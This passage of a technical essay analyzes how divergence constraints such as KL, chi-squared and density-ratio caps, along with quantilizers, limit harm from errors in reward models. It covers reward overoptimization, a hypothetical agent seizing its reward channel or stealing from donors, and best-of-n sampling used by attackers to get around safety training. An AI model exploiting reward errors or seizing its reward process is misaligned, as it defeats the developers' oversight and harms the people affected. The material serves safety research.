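The bound also requires a finite R. Huang and colleagues describe normalizing or clipping a reward model's scores to a fixed range as natural and routine. Without that step, one score of 1,000 at β = 0.1 could raise an output's ratio to about 10,000 even under chi-squared. A developer who wants a guarantee from this proposition should therefore clip the reward and hold β fixed. Even then, a policy that has not reached the optimum may not satisfy the bound.

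### Comparing penalties by useful change

A given β is stricter under some penalties than others, so a fairer test is whether a penalty can allow a useful change while blocking a harmful one. Huang and colleagues construct a suitable example with four possible outputs. The numbers here use their formulas with n = 1,000 human comparisons.

The reference policy gives a decent answer half the time, with a true reward of ½. Two rare answers each have probability 1 in 2,000. One is excellent, with a true reward of 1. The other is worthless, with a true reward of 0, as are all the remaining answers. There is a fair chance that the comparisons include neither rare answer, so the data can't distinguish them. The reward model may then score the worthless rare answer 1 and the excellent one 0.

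At β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare answer 95.7% of the time and the decent answer 4.3%. With the same β and the same faulty reward model, the mixed chi-squared policy gives the decent answer 99.4% of the time and the worthless rare one 0.5%. With a density-ratio cap of 2, the figures are 99.9% and 0.1%. Both the mixed penalty and the cap allow almost all of the useful change, which only requires doubling the probability of a common answer.

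Tuning β largely fixes KL's problem here. At the best value, about 0.145, the policy gives the decent answer 94% of the time and the worthless rare one 3%. A larger β would leave too much probability on the other worthless outputs, and a smaller β would put too much on the rare one. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate example in which no value of β works well for KL.

The chi-squared penalty also limits rare answers that deserve their high scores. Its effect depends only on the density ratio and the reward, so it is the same whether a high score is correct or mistaken. If the high score in this example had been correct, the KL policy would have given the excellent rare answer 95.7% of the time and the mixed chi-squared policy only 0.5%. Chi-squared is therefore attractive when most of the useful improvement comes from choosing among common outputs, but much less so when training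 is meant to bring out a rare skill.

### Why total variation favours the most suspect actions

Cohen and colleagues' theorem about total variation limits covers whole sequences of actions. They call an action value-optimal if no other action at that point leads to a higher expected proxy reward over the rest of the sequence, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Only value-optimal actions can be more likely under the optimal policy than under the reference.

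The proof is by contradiction. If the best policy within the limit raised the probability of an action that is not value-optimal, one could move a tiny amount of probability from a sequence that begins with this action to a sequence of value-optimal actions. Removing the probability would reduce the total variation by that amount, and adding it elsewhere would increase the total variation by at most the same amount. The new policy would stay within the limit and have a higher expected reward, so the original policy could not have been the best.

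The theorem holds however good the reference policy is, even if it imitates trustworthy people perfectly. Cohen and colleagues have in mind settings where near-maximal reward is a bad sign, for instance because an agent can get it only by taking control of the process that issues the reward. In such a setting, the optimized policy adds probability only to the actions that the constraint is meant to prevent.

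They prefer KL because it keeps impossible outcomes impossible, but this matters little for an ordinary language model, which gives every token at least a tiny probability. For rare but possible outputs, KL's advantage depends on β. In the example with one mistaken reward, the output's probability under the total variation penalty is 100% at both values of β, while under KL it is 2.2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05.

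## Proved limits on expected harm when reward errors are rare and large

Limiting the probability of harmful outputs is enough when they are all about equally bad. But reward errors can differ in size by many orders of magnitude, and an output that appears once in a million samples can dominate the average error if its own error is large enough. The proxy reward of an output is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If optimization raises the average of U by 5 and the average of X by 4, the average of V rises by only 1. A limit on the rise in average error therefore limits how much of the measured improvement can be false.

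### What each constraint requires of the error

The earlier limits on p suggest how rare large errors must be for the average error to stay bounded. Suppose errors above x have probability q under the reference policy. A policy that raises this probability to p adds roughly p · x to the average error, so x must grow no faster than 1/p as the errors become rarer. Under a KL budget, p shrinks only like 1/log(1/q), so q must fall exponentially as x grows. Under a chi-squared budget, p shrinks like √q, so q need only fall like 1/x². Under a density-ratio cap, p shrinks like q, so q need only fall like 1/x. Under a total variation budget, p does not shrink to zero, so the errors must have a maximum.

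Textbook inequalities turn this rough argument into exact bounds. In the table, E_ref is the average under the reference policy, X₊ is the error with negative values replaced by zero, and k is α/(α − 1).

| Constraint | Upper bound on the average error under π | What must be finite under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| KL ≤ K | (K + log E_ref[e^(tX)]) / t, for any t > 0 | the average of e^(tX), for some t > 0 |
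| Chi-squared ≤ C | E_ref[X] + √(C · Var_ref[X]) | the variance |
| Rényi of order α ≤ D | e^(D/k) · (E_ref[X₊^k])^(1/k) | the average of X₊^k |
| Density ratio ≤ c | c · E_ref[X₊] | the mean |
| Total variation ≤ δ | E_ref[X] + δ · (largest X − smallest X) | the range of X |

The KL bound is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. If we reweight the reference policy by e^(tX), the KL divergence of π from the reweighted policy equals KL(π‖π_ref) − t · E_π[X] + log E_ref[e^(tX)]. This divergence cannot be negative, so rearranging gives the bound.

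If the error has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best choice of t limits the rise in average error to σ√(2K), or about 4.5 standard deviations when K is 10 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same square-root limit for the gain in any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the KL-optimal policy exactly reaches this limit when rewards are normal.

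For chi-squared, the rise in the average error X is the reference-average of (w − 1) times (X − E_ref[X]), where w is the density ratio. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this rise by the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the variance of X under the reference. Hölder's inequality generalizes the bound to other Rényi orders. Higher orders require only lower moments of the error to be finite. Order 1.1 needs a finite 11th moment, order 2 a second moment, and order 4 a moment of order 4/3.

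The bound for the cap follows directly because no output's contribution can grow by more than a factor of c. The exact worst case is the average over the largest 1/c of errors, which financial analysts call the conditional value at risk. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) describe this result in *What's in a ball?*, a study of worst-case models in finance and insurance.

### Unlimited error at vanishing KL divergence

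A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(tx) times that probability grows without limit for every t > 0. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, as are financial returns. The KL row of the table gives no bound for heavy-tailed errors, because the average of e^(tX), where X is the error, is infinite for every t > 0.

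Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting KL divergence from a heavy-tailed distribution does not bound the mean. By their Theorem 1, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. To construct it, they choose a constant c and a threshold t, and give the outcomes above t a total probability of c/t without changing their relative proportions. These outcomes contribute at least c to the mean, however large t is, because each exceeds t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q), where q is the original probability of an outcome above t. Because the tail is heavy, log(1/q) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence falls to zero as t increases.

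The following table uses an example that is not in the paper, an error with a Pareto distribution of tail index 3, which exceeds x with probability x^(−3) for every x above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. With c = 10, the average error rises by about 15 in every row. The last column applies the normal-distribution limit √(2K) to a true reward with standard deviation 1.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, before and after | KL, nats | Chi-squared | Density ratio above t | Largest possible gain in true reward |
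|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ → 0.1 | 1.06 | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² → 0.001 | 0.020 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 0.20 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ → 10⁻⁵ | 0.00029 | 10⁸ | 10¹³ | 0.024 |
| 100 million | 10⁻²⁴ → 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000038 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁷ | 0.0028 |

In the second row, for example, the KL divergence is 0.001 · log(10⁹), or 0.0207, minus about 0.001 because everything else becomes slightly less probable. The harmless reweighting of two good answers in the first worked example has the same KL divergence, but here the average error rises from 1.5 to 16.5. Further down the table, the KL divergence tends to zero while chi-squared and the density ratio grow without limit.

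When matched to a top-1% quantilizer, as earlier, a chi-squared budget of 99 limits the rise in average error to √(99 · 0.75), or about 8.6, and a density-ratio cap of 100 limits it to 5.5. The corresponding KL budget of 4.61 nats sets no limit on it.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text and that the tokens the model chooses fully determine that text, as in standard RLHF. The proof applies the two-ratio policy from the limits on p to the texts with a proxy reward above t, so the KL divergence stays the same. A policy that picks each token with its conditional probability under the new distribution over texts reproduces that distribution exactly.

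Theorem 2 covers light-tailed quantities X, meaning that the average of e^(tX) is finite for some t > 0. For these, a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the change in the mean, and the change tends to zero as the divergence does. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives a quick alternative proof. If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, the two theorems together imply that some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

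Adjusting β does not help. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post presenting the same results, notes that the penalized objective has no maximum in this case, because the reward term can grow without limit while the penalty stays near zero.

The mean can even be infinite, as in Blanchet and Murthy's worst case. Kruse and colleagues proved in 2015 that any positive KL budget, however small, allows this for the heavy-tailed reference distributions they study.

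### Where chi-squared fails too

A limit on chi-squared divergence controls the average error only when the errors have finite variance, which for a power law means a tail index above 2. With an index of 1.5, the errors have a mean of 3 but infinite variance. Kwa and colleagues' construction, again with c = 10, then raises the average error by about 30 with a chi-squared divergence of roughly 100/√t, which is about 1 at a threshold of t = 10,000 and 0.01 at t = 100 million. Increasing c increases the error, and a high enough threshold still makes the divergence arbitrarily small.

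A Rényi constraint limits the average error in this case if its order is above 3. In general, a power law with tail index a requires an order above a/(a − 1), which rises steeply as a approaches 1. A density-ratio cap limits the average error for any index above 1, but it allows more harm when the tail is heavier. With a cap of 100, the average error can rise from 1.5 to 7.0 at index 3 and from 3 to 65 at index 1.5. At an index of 1 or less, the average error is infinite before any optimization, and only a limit on the reward itself can help.

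A chi-squared limit that controls the mean error may still leave its variance uncontrolled. Kruse and colleagues' result for power laws implies that if the reference has tail index a, a limit on the divergence of order α allows policies with any tail index above a(α − 1)/α. For chi-squared (α = 2) and a reference index of 3, the policy's index can be anything above 1.5. The mean error is then finite, but its variance can be infinite, in which case an average over a few thousand samples would estimate the mean poorly.

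Many heavy-tailed distributions are much less extreme than power laws. A lognormal error has finite moments of every order, so a limit on chi-squared or on any Rényi divergence of order above 1 bounds its mean, while a limit on KL does not. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study tails that fall like exp(−x^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. They prove that under a Rényi budget of D, at any order above 1, the gain in proxy reward grows at most like D^(1/θ). At large budgets this is far tighter than the Hölder bound in the first table, which grows exponentially with D. At small budgets it is less informative than the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the change in the mean, which vanishes when D is zero, because it contains a constant that does not. The theorem limits only how far the proxy can rise, and does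 not guarantee that any of the rise reflects a gain in true reward.

Chi-squared may be stricter than necessary when errors are lognormal or have tails like exp(−x^θ). Kruse and colleagues construct f-divergences that keep the worst-case mean finite for these errors. In their divergences, f grows faster than KL's w log w but more slowly than any power of w above 1. They object that chi-squared and its relatives exclude alternatives with qualitatively heavier tails, which is a problem for an insurer who does not know the true distribution of losses. A developer who chooses the policy would usually welcome that exclusion, though.

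### Light tails are not enough either

The KL penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) that in this case, if the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero.

There is a shorter argument than the paper's. The KL-optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so optimization treats the true reward as if there were no error. With normal distributions, the averages of V and X rise by Var(V)/β and Var(X)/β. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the true reward, a fifth of the proxy gain is false at every β, and the rest is real. (The argument requires the average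 of e^(U/β) to be finite for every β, which excludes exactly exponential tails.)

Independence matters as much as light tails. Suppose the true reward V and the error X are jointly normal with variances 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, so that outputs the reward model overrates tend to be bad. Under the KL-optimal policy, the proxy reward rises by 2/β and the true reward falls by 0.5/β. The true reward therefore falls without limit as β tends to zero, even though all the tails are light. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that selecting for a high proxy always raises the true reward when rewards and errors are normal and correlated, but they assume that the true reward has the larger variance, which excludes this example.

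Nor is it enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. Outputs with a very high proxy reward then come almost entirely from that middle band, so the average true reward stops growing. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but selection favours the top of the band, so the limit should be 1.)

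Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the open reward models they sampled. Their theorem predicts no overoptimization when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, but Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and true reward explains the discrepancy. If so, replacing KL with a constraint that handles heavy tails would not by itself eliminate ordinary overoptimization.

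### A cap limits harm without securing benefit

A density-ratio cap keeps the average error finite as long as the mean error under the reference is finite, which is the weakest assumption needed by any constraint in the table, but it does not guarantee that the true reward improves. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 5 applies to a policy that samples from the reference and keeps only outputs whose proxy reward is at least t. If a reference output reaches t with probability q, this policy is a quantilizer that keeps a fraction q of the reference, and its density ratio never exceeds 1/q.

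The theorem assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that the tail of X is regular and sufficiently heavier than the tail of V. Under these assumptions, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to its reference value as t increases.

This is because when one of two independent quantities has a much heavier tail, their sum is usually extreme because that quantity alone is extreme. The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges. Very low values of V are too rare to matter. For ordinary values, the tail of X is so flat that the sum is about equally likely to reach t whatever V is, so selection leaves the distribution of V in this range nearly unchanged. Moderately high values would require both V and X to be unusually large, which is much less likely than one huge error. Values of V near or above t are even rarer than errors of that size.

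The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a standard normal true reward and the Pareto error with index 3.

| Fraction of the reference kept | Density-ratio cap | Rise in average true reward | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.31 | 13 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.14 | 31 |
| one in a million | 1 million | 0.03 | 149 |

The true reward peaks when the quantilizer keeps around a tenth of the reference. Beyond that, stricter selection mostly picks out larger errors. The proxy reward, which is the true reward plus the error, rises in every row, so a developer couldn't use it to tell where to stop. By contrast, Theorem 6 shows that stricter selection raises the average true reward without limit if errors are independent, their tails are lighter than every exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit.

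When the error depends on the true reward, selecting outputs for high proxy reward can be harmful rather than merely useless. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the useless outcome the weak form of Goodhart's law and the harmful outcome the strong form, and show that the tail of the error helps determine which occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which the true reward is never negative, averages 1 under the reference, and tends to be low where the error is large. If the error's tail index is 3 and its smallest value is 1, selecting outputs with a proxy reward above 100 leaves an average true reward of about one millionth, even though the density ratio and the average error are both finite. A cap on the density ratio therefore protects against losses only to the extent that the average loss under the reference is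 limited.

### Whether training would find these policies

The heavy-tail theorems show that bad policies exist within a small KL budget, but they don't show that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues describe their low-KL policies as just one family of high-scoring policies. They think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during penalized training, in which case the true reward might grow too.

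They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL budget, or with a controller that holds the divergence near a target. Theorem 2 then puts an upper limit on the true reward, and they expect it to end near its starting value. Their informal argument considers a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Exploiting larger errors uses more of the KL budget, which the policy can offset by exploiting errors less often or by letting ordinary quality fall back towards the reference. Once errors supply most of the proxy reward, lowering ordinary quality reduces that reward much less than exploiting errors less often does.

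Sampling also makes the most extreme policies hard to reach. In the second row of the Pareto table, the reference produces the relevant outputs once in a trillion tries, so a training run that learns only from its own samples would almost certainly not sample one at the start. The policy would have to reach them by learning from a series of smaller reward errors, each common enough to sample and similar enough to the next for the policy to generalize.

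The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* warned that a policy which behaves normally except on a tiny fraction of outputs would be hard to recognize from its behaviour. A commenter replied that outputs with rewards large enough to change the policy should be easy to spot as outliers during training. The reply from the post's side accepted this for current methods but raised a concern about future ones, in which a model might pursue high reward in situations it never sampled. Recording the largest rewards in each training batch adds little overhead and would catch the simplest version of the problem.

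Bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in its strict form. Mroueh notes that reward models usually end in a linear layer and so have no maximum score, but developers can clip the scores. Even without clipping, a language model with a finite context length can produce only finitely many texts, so the rewards for its outputs have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues reply that the theory still applies to rewards that follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to sufficiently large values.

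The KL divergence needed to raise the average error therefore depends on the level of the bound. If developers clipped the Pareto error at 10,000, moving 0.001 of probability to the clipped outputs would raise the average error by 10 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. If they clipped it at 100, the same increase would require about one nat.

Clipping rewards can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

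## The worst-case guarantee of quantilizers and other density-ratio caps

A density-ratio cap limits expected harm even when designers know only the average harm under the reference policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a decision rule on this fact in 2015 and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer with a human-like reference as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

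### A quantilizer with ten actions

A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and keeps the best ones until their combined reference probability reaches a chosen fraction q. It then samples one of the kept actions, each with probability equal to its reference probability divided by q.

Suppose an AI agent has one day to raise money for a charity. The reference policy imitates human fundraisers, and the proxy reward is the amount raised. One fundraiser in a thousand would steal from donors' bank accounts, which brings in the most money. The table shows a quantilizer with q = 0.2.

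| Action | Money raised | Reference probability | Quantilizer probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal from donors' accounts | $100,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Phone past large donors | $5,000 | 0.049 | 0.245 | 5 |
| Hold an auction | $3,000 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 3.75 |
| Hold a raffle | $3,000 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 3.75 |
| Organize a sponsored run | $2,000 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Email past donors | $1,500 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
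| Sell cakes | $800 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Collect in the street | $600 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wash cars | $400 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Put up posters | $100 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The top two actions have a combined reference probability of 0.05, which leaves room for another 0.15. The auction and the raffle tie for third place, and their combined reference probability of 0.20 is more than the remaining 0.15. The quantilizer therefore keeps three quarters of each, which gives the auction a probability of 0.12 · 0.75 / 0.2, or 0.45. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) handles ties the same way, sharing the remaining probability in proportion to the reference.

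The quantilizer raises $3,975 on average, compared with $1,795 for the reference. It steals once in 200 days, whereas a maximizer would steal every day.

### The cost bound and the optimality theorem

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. The quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its reference probability, so its expected cost is

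Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (π_ref(a)/q) · c(a) = E_ref[c] / q

Sampling from the top 10% of actions therefore costs at most 10 times as much on average as sampling from the reference, and sampling from the top 1% costs at most 100 times as much. If theft does $200,000 of hidden damage, the average hidden cost is $200 a day for the reference, $1,000 for the quantilizer and $200,000 for the maximizer. The quantilizer's cost is exactly at its bound of five times the reference's, because theft is the only action with a hidden cost and the quantilizer raised theft's probability to the cap.

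Suppose designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages k under the reference. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer then has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy whose worst-case expected cost is at most k/q.

The main step of the proof is to show that any policy's worst-case expected cost is k times its largest density ratio, w. It cannot be higher, by the same argument as for the quantilizer. To see that it can reach this value, let a* be the action with ratio w, and suppose every other action has zero cost. If a* has cost k/π_ref(a*), the expected cost under the reference is k. The policy takes a* with probability w · π_ref(a*), so its expected cost is w · k.

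A policy therefore meets the limit of k/q only if none of its density ratios exceeds 1/q. A quantilizer has the highest proxy reward of any policy under this cap, because it raises the density ratios of the top-scoring actions to the cap first.

### Why a KL penalty lacks this guarantee

The fundraising quantilizer has a KL divergence of 1.39 nats from its reference. With the same KL budget, the policy that raises the most money steals 29% of the time, 288 times as often as the reference. Its worst-case expected cost is therefore 288k, compared with 5k for the quantilizer.

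A quantilizer with q = 1/288 has the same worst-case cost as the KL-optimal policy but raises more on average, about $32,400 compared with $30,100. The KL formula gives each action a ratio that depends on its reward, so phoning large donors gets a much smaller ratio than theft. But the worst-case cost depends only on the largest ratio. Since theft already has a ratio of 288, raising the ratio for phoning large donors to 288 would not increase the worst-case cost.

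A density-ratio cap is the right constraint when designers know only the mean cost. The earlier bounds on average error imply that a KL or chi-squared limit is enough only if designers also know that the largest costs are sufficiently rare.

Adding a bonus for likely actions, such as log π_ref(a), to a maximizer's reward does not give the guarantee either. The maximizer still picks a single action, so its density ratio at that action is 1/π_ref(a), which is extremely large if the action is a long text.

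### When quantilizing helps

The best q depends on the average hidden cost. The next table gives the average amount the charity keeps after paying for the hidden damage.

| Fraction q | Money raised | Left if theft does $200,000 of damage | Left if theft does $1 million of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the reference) | $1,795 | $1,595 | $795 |
| 0.6 | $2,617 | $2,283 | $950 |
| 0.25 | $3,780 | $2,980 | −$220 |
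| 0.2 | $3,975 | $2,975 | −$1,025 |
| 0.05 | $6,900 | $2,900 | −$13,100 |
| 0.001 (always stealing) | $100,000 | −$100,000 | −$900,000 |

Quantilizing beats copying the reference here because some fairly common actions, such as auctions, raise much more money than average. If all legitimate methods raised about the same amount, a smaller q would add risk for almost no benefit, and copying would be best. If no action had hidden harm, a designer could safely maximize over the actions that the reference sometimes takes.

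The guarantee also assumes that the true reward never exceeds the proxy. Suppose that putting up posters attracts volunteers worth $4,000, which the proxy ignores. With a reference probability of 0.05, this hidden benefit averages $200 a day, which cancels the average cost of theft when each theft costs $200,000. Designers who checked only the average gap between proxy and true reward would find none. But the quantilizer never puts up posters, so it loses the benefit and still loses an average of $1,000 a day to theft.

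If hidden gains and losses can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the reference exactly has any guarantee, because any other policy might drop the gains and keep the losses. MIRI lists a related finding by Taylor, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. If gains are unlimited but no action can lose more than a known amount, maximizing also has a guarantee. Either maximizing or copying then has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers, so there is no reason to quantilize.

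Quantilizing therefore suits tasks where a moderate improvement on human performance is enough and people's behaviour already avoids the harms that the proxy omits. It is much less suitable for open-ended tasks, because an ordinary action can have large and unpredictable effects, good or bad.

### A guarantee under corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) studies quantilizing without a human reference. An agent moves among N states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each, but in up to m corrupt states the observed reward may be false. In one example, a household robot prefers the shower because it observes a falsely high reward there. The paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner can settle permanently in a corrupt state and lose almost all the achievable reward. The same can happen to a Bayesian agent that tries to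 maximize the true reward, because nothing it observes reveals which states are corrupt.

Their quantilizing agent explores first, then chooses at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ and stays in the one it chose. Suppose that at least (1 − δ)N of the N states qualify. At most m of them are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most m/((1 − δ)N). If it picks a state that isn't corrupt, its true reward is at least δ. When 1 − δ = √(m/N), the expected true reward is therefore at least (1 − √(m/N))². With 10,000 states, 100 of them corrupt, this bound is 0.81.

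The reference here is a uniform choice over states, which is trustworthy only because few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also show that randomizing is unnecessary if the agent can observe a state's reward from more than 2m different states. Most of those observations must then be correct, so a majority vote reveals the true reward.

### Best-of-n sampling as a cap

Best-of-n sampling caps the density ratio at n without any training. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return an output only if that output is among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n times the output's reference probability. The cap doesn't depend on how the winner is chosen, so it holds even if the reward model is badly wrong.

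*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that when no two outputs have the same reward, best-of-n sampling produces each output with probability exactly Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a single reference output scores no higher than this one and G is the chance that it scores lower. When each output is very unlikely under the reference, the density ratio is close to n · Fⁿ⁻¹. With n = 100, the ratio is about 100 for the best outputs, 37 at the 99th percentile of reward and 0.6 at the 95th.

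A top-1% quantilizer has the same cap of 100 as best-of-100, and producing an output by rejection sampling takes about 100 samples on average. The optimality theorem implies that its proxy reward is at least as high as that of best-of-100. It beats a random reference output 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. The difference is small, and best-of-100 uses a fixed number of samples and doesn't need an estimate of the score that marks the top 1%.

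Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for n = 100, a formula researchers had often treated as exact. If the reference has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as with long texts. Mroueh gives similar bounds for Rényi divergence, and the order-2 bound limits the chi-squared divergence of best-of-100 to about 49.

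Best-of-n limits rare outputs much more tightly than its KL divergence alone guarantees. Best-of-100 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 1 in 10,000, but another policy with the same KL divergence (3.6 nats) can raise it to 31%. Plots that compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence don't show this difference.

The protection weakens as n grows. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers use best-of-n to get around a model's safety training. With 10,000 attempts, the cap is 10,000. Sampling many outputs for every answer also takes a lot of compute, so researchers have trained models to imitate the results of best-of-n. The imitation is only approximate and may exceed the cap on some outputs. In a comment thread in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one person wrote that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

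### Enforcing a cap by rejection

Developers can also put a cap on a policy that they have already trained. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, describe a procedure that does this for any threshold t. It samples an output y from the trained policy π and accepts it with probability

min(1, t · π_ref(y)/π(y))

If the sampler rejects an output, it samples again. Let ν be the probability of accepting on a single try. The final probability of y is min(π(y), t · π_ref(y))/ν, so its density ratio to π_ref is at most t/ν.

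The amplified policy from the first worked example produces a harmful output 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the reference. With t = 10, the procedure always accepts the two good outputs and accepts the harmful one 10% of the time. It accepts 91% of samples overall, so the harmful output's final probability is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. Its density ratio is 11 instead of 10 because rejecting some samples raises the probability of the outputs that remain. A threshold of about 9.09 gives a ratio of 10.

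The procedure needs the probability of the whole output under both policies, which is easy to compute for language models. It works best when the trained policy rarely exceeds the threshold. If ν is small, the final cap of t/ν is loose and each answer takes many tries.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues designed this procedure to stop generative models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. For each copyrighted work, they compare the model with a safe model trained without access to that work. If the max-divergence between the two is at most k bits for every work and every prompt, the model is k-near access-free. For any prompt, the model's chance of producing something substantially similar to a work is then at most 2^k times the safe model's. The safe model's chance is usually tiny, because it could match a long work only by accident.

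Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the data into two halves, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each. For any work, one of the models has never seen it. They combine the models by giving each output the smaller of its two probabilities and rescaling so that the total is 1. Suppose each model recites a different memorized text half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. The combined model never recites either text, and no output is more than twice as likely as under either original.

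Vyas and colleagues tested the rejection procedure on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to which they had added many copies of two extra images. The generator often reproduced both images. With a threshold of 500 bits, the procedure rejected 3.5% of its outputs, and none of 2,000 samples from the resulting model was a copy of either image. The threshold allows a factor of 2^500, but they estimate that a safe model would produce a given image with a probability of about 2^(−7,680), so the bound remains far below 2^(−7,000). Whether a cap is strict enough depends on how unlikely the unwanted event is under the reference.

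Their framework also allows KL divergence, but the guarantee then needs the extra assumption that the logarithm of the density ratio stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of its average, except with some probability δ. The bound becomes 2^((1+ε)k) times the safe model's probability, plus δ. Vyas and colleagues compare this bound with the relaxed form of differential privacy, which has the same weakness for rare outputs.

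In the first worked example, the harmful output is the one whose log ratio is far from the average, and the amplified policy produces it 10% of the time. The smallest useful δ is therefore 0.1, and the bound allows the harmful output a probability of just over 10%. The KL version thus protects against rare outputs only if large density ratios have separately been shown to be rare. Vyas and colleagues warn, however, that max-divergence may be too strict for some uses and exclude models that are arguably safe.

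Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that even max-divergence does not protect against a user who sends many prompts. For any k above zero, it constructs a model that is k-near access-free but lets a user recover the entire training set. When k is small, each answer can be a coin flip slightly biased towards one bit of the data, and enough repetitions reveal the bit. A cap on each answer therefore does not limit what a user can assemble from many answers.

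Cohen also shows that the two-model construction can fail on a single prompt. The construction's value of k depends on how much the two models agree, and given a prompt that describes a book's ideas, one model may reproduce the book while the other outputs something unrelated. He constructs a training algorithm for which the combined model outputs the book verbatim in this case. He adds that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

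### Risky references and very small fractions

Multiplying the reference's expected cost by 1/q is acceptable only if that cost is already small. The hardest cases are tasks at which the reference rarely succeeds. Suppose a human-like reference proposes a real cure for some disease once in a billion attempts, and something dangerous with an equally high proxy score once in ten billion. A quantilizer with q small enough to keep only these two kinds of proposal gives a dangerous one 9% of the time. Reducing q further does not help, because both kinds have the same proxy score.

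No policy does better than the quantilizer with the same information, so progress on such tasks has to come from a better proxy, a better reference, or dividing the task into steps that people often perform well.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, asks where trusted distributions come from and how designers should estimate their average error. Its rule for choosing q is to divide the average error under the reference by the largest expected error the designers will accept. But rare costs make the average hard to measure. In the fundraising example, a designer who watched the reference for 1,000 days would have a 37% chance of seeing no theft, in which case they might conclude that the hidden cost was zero.

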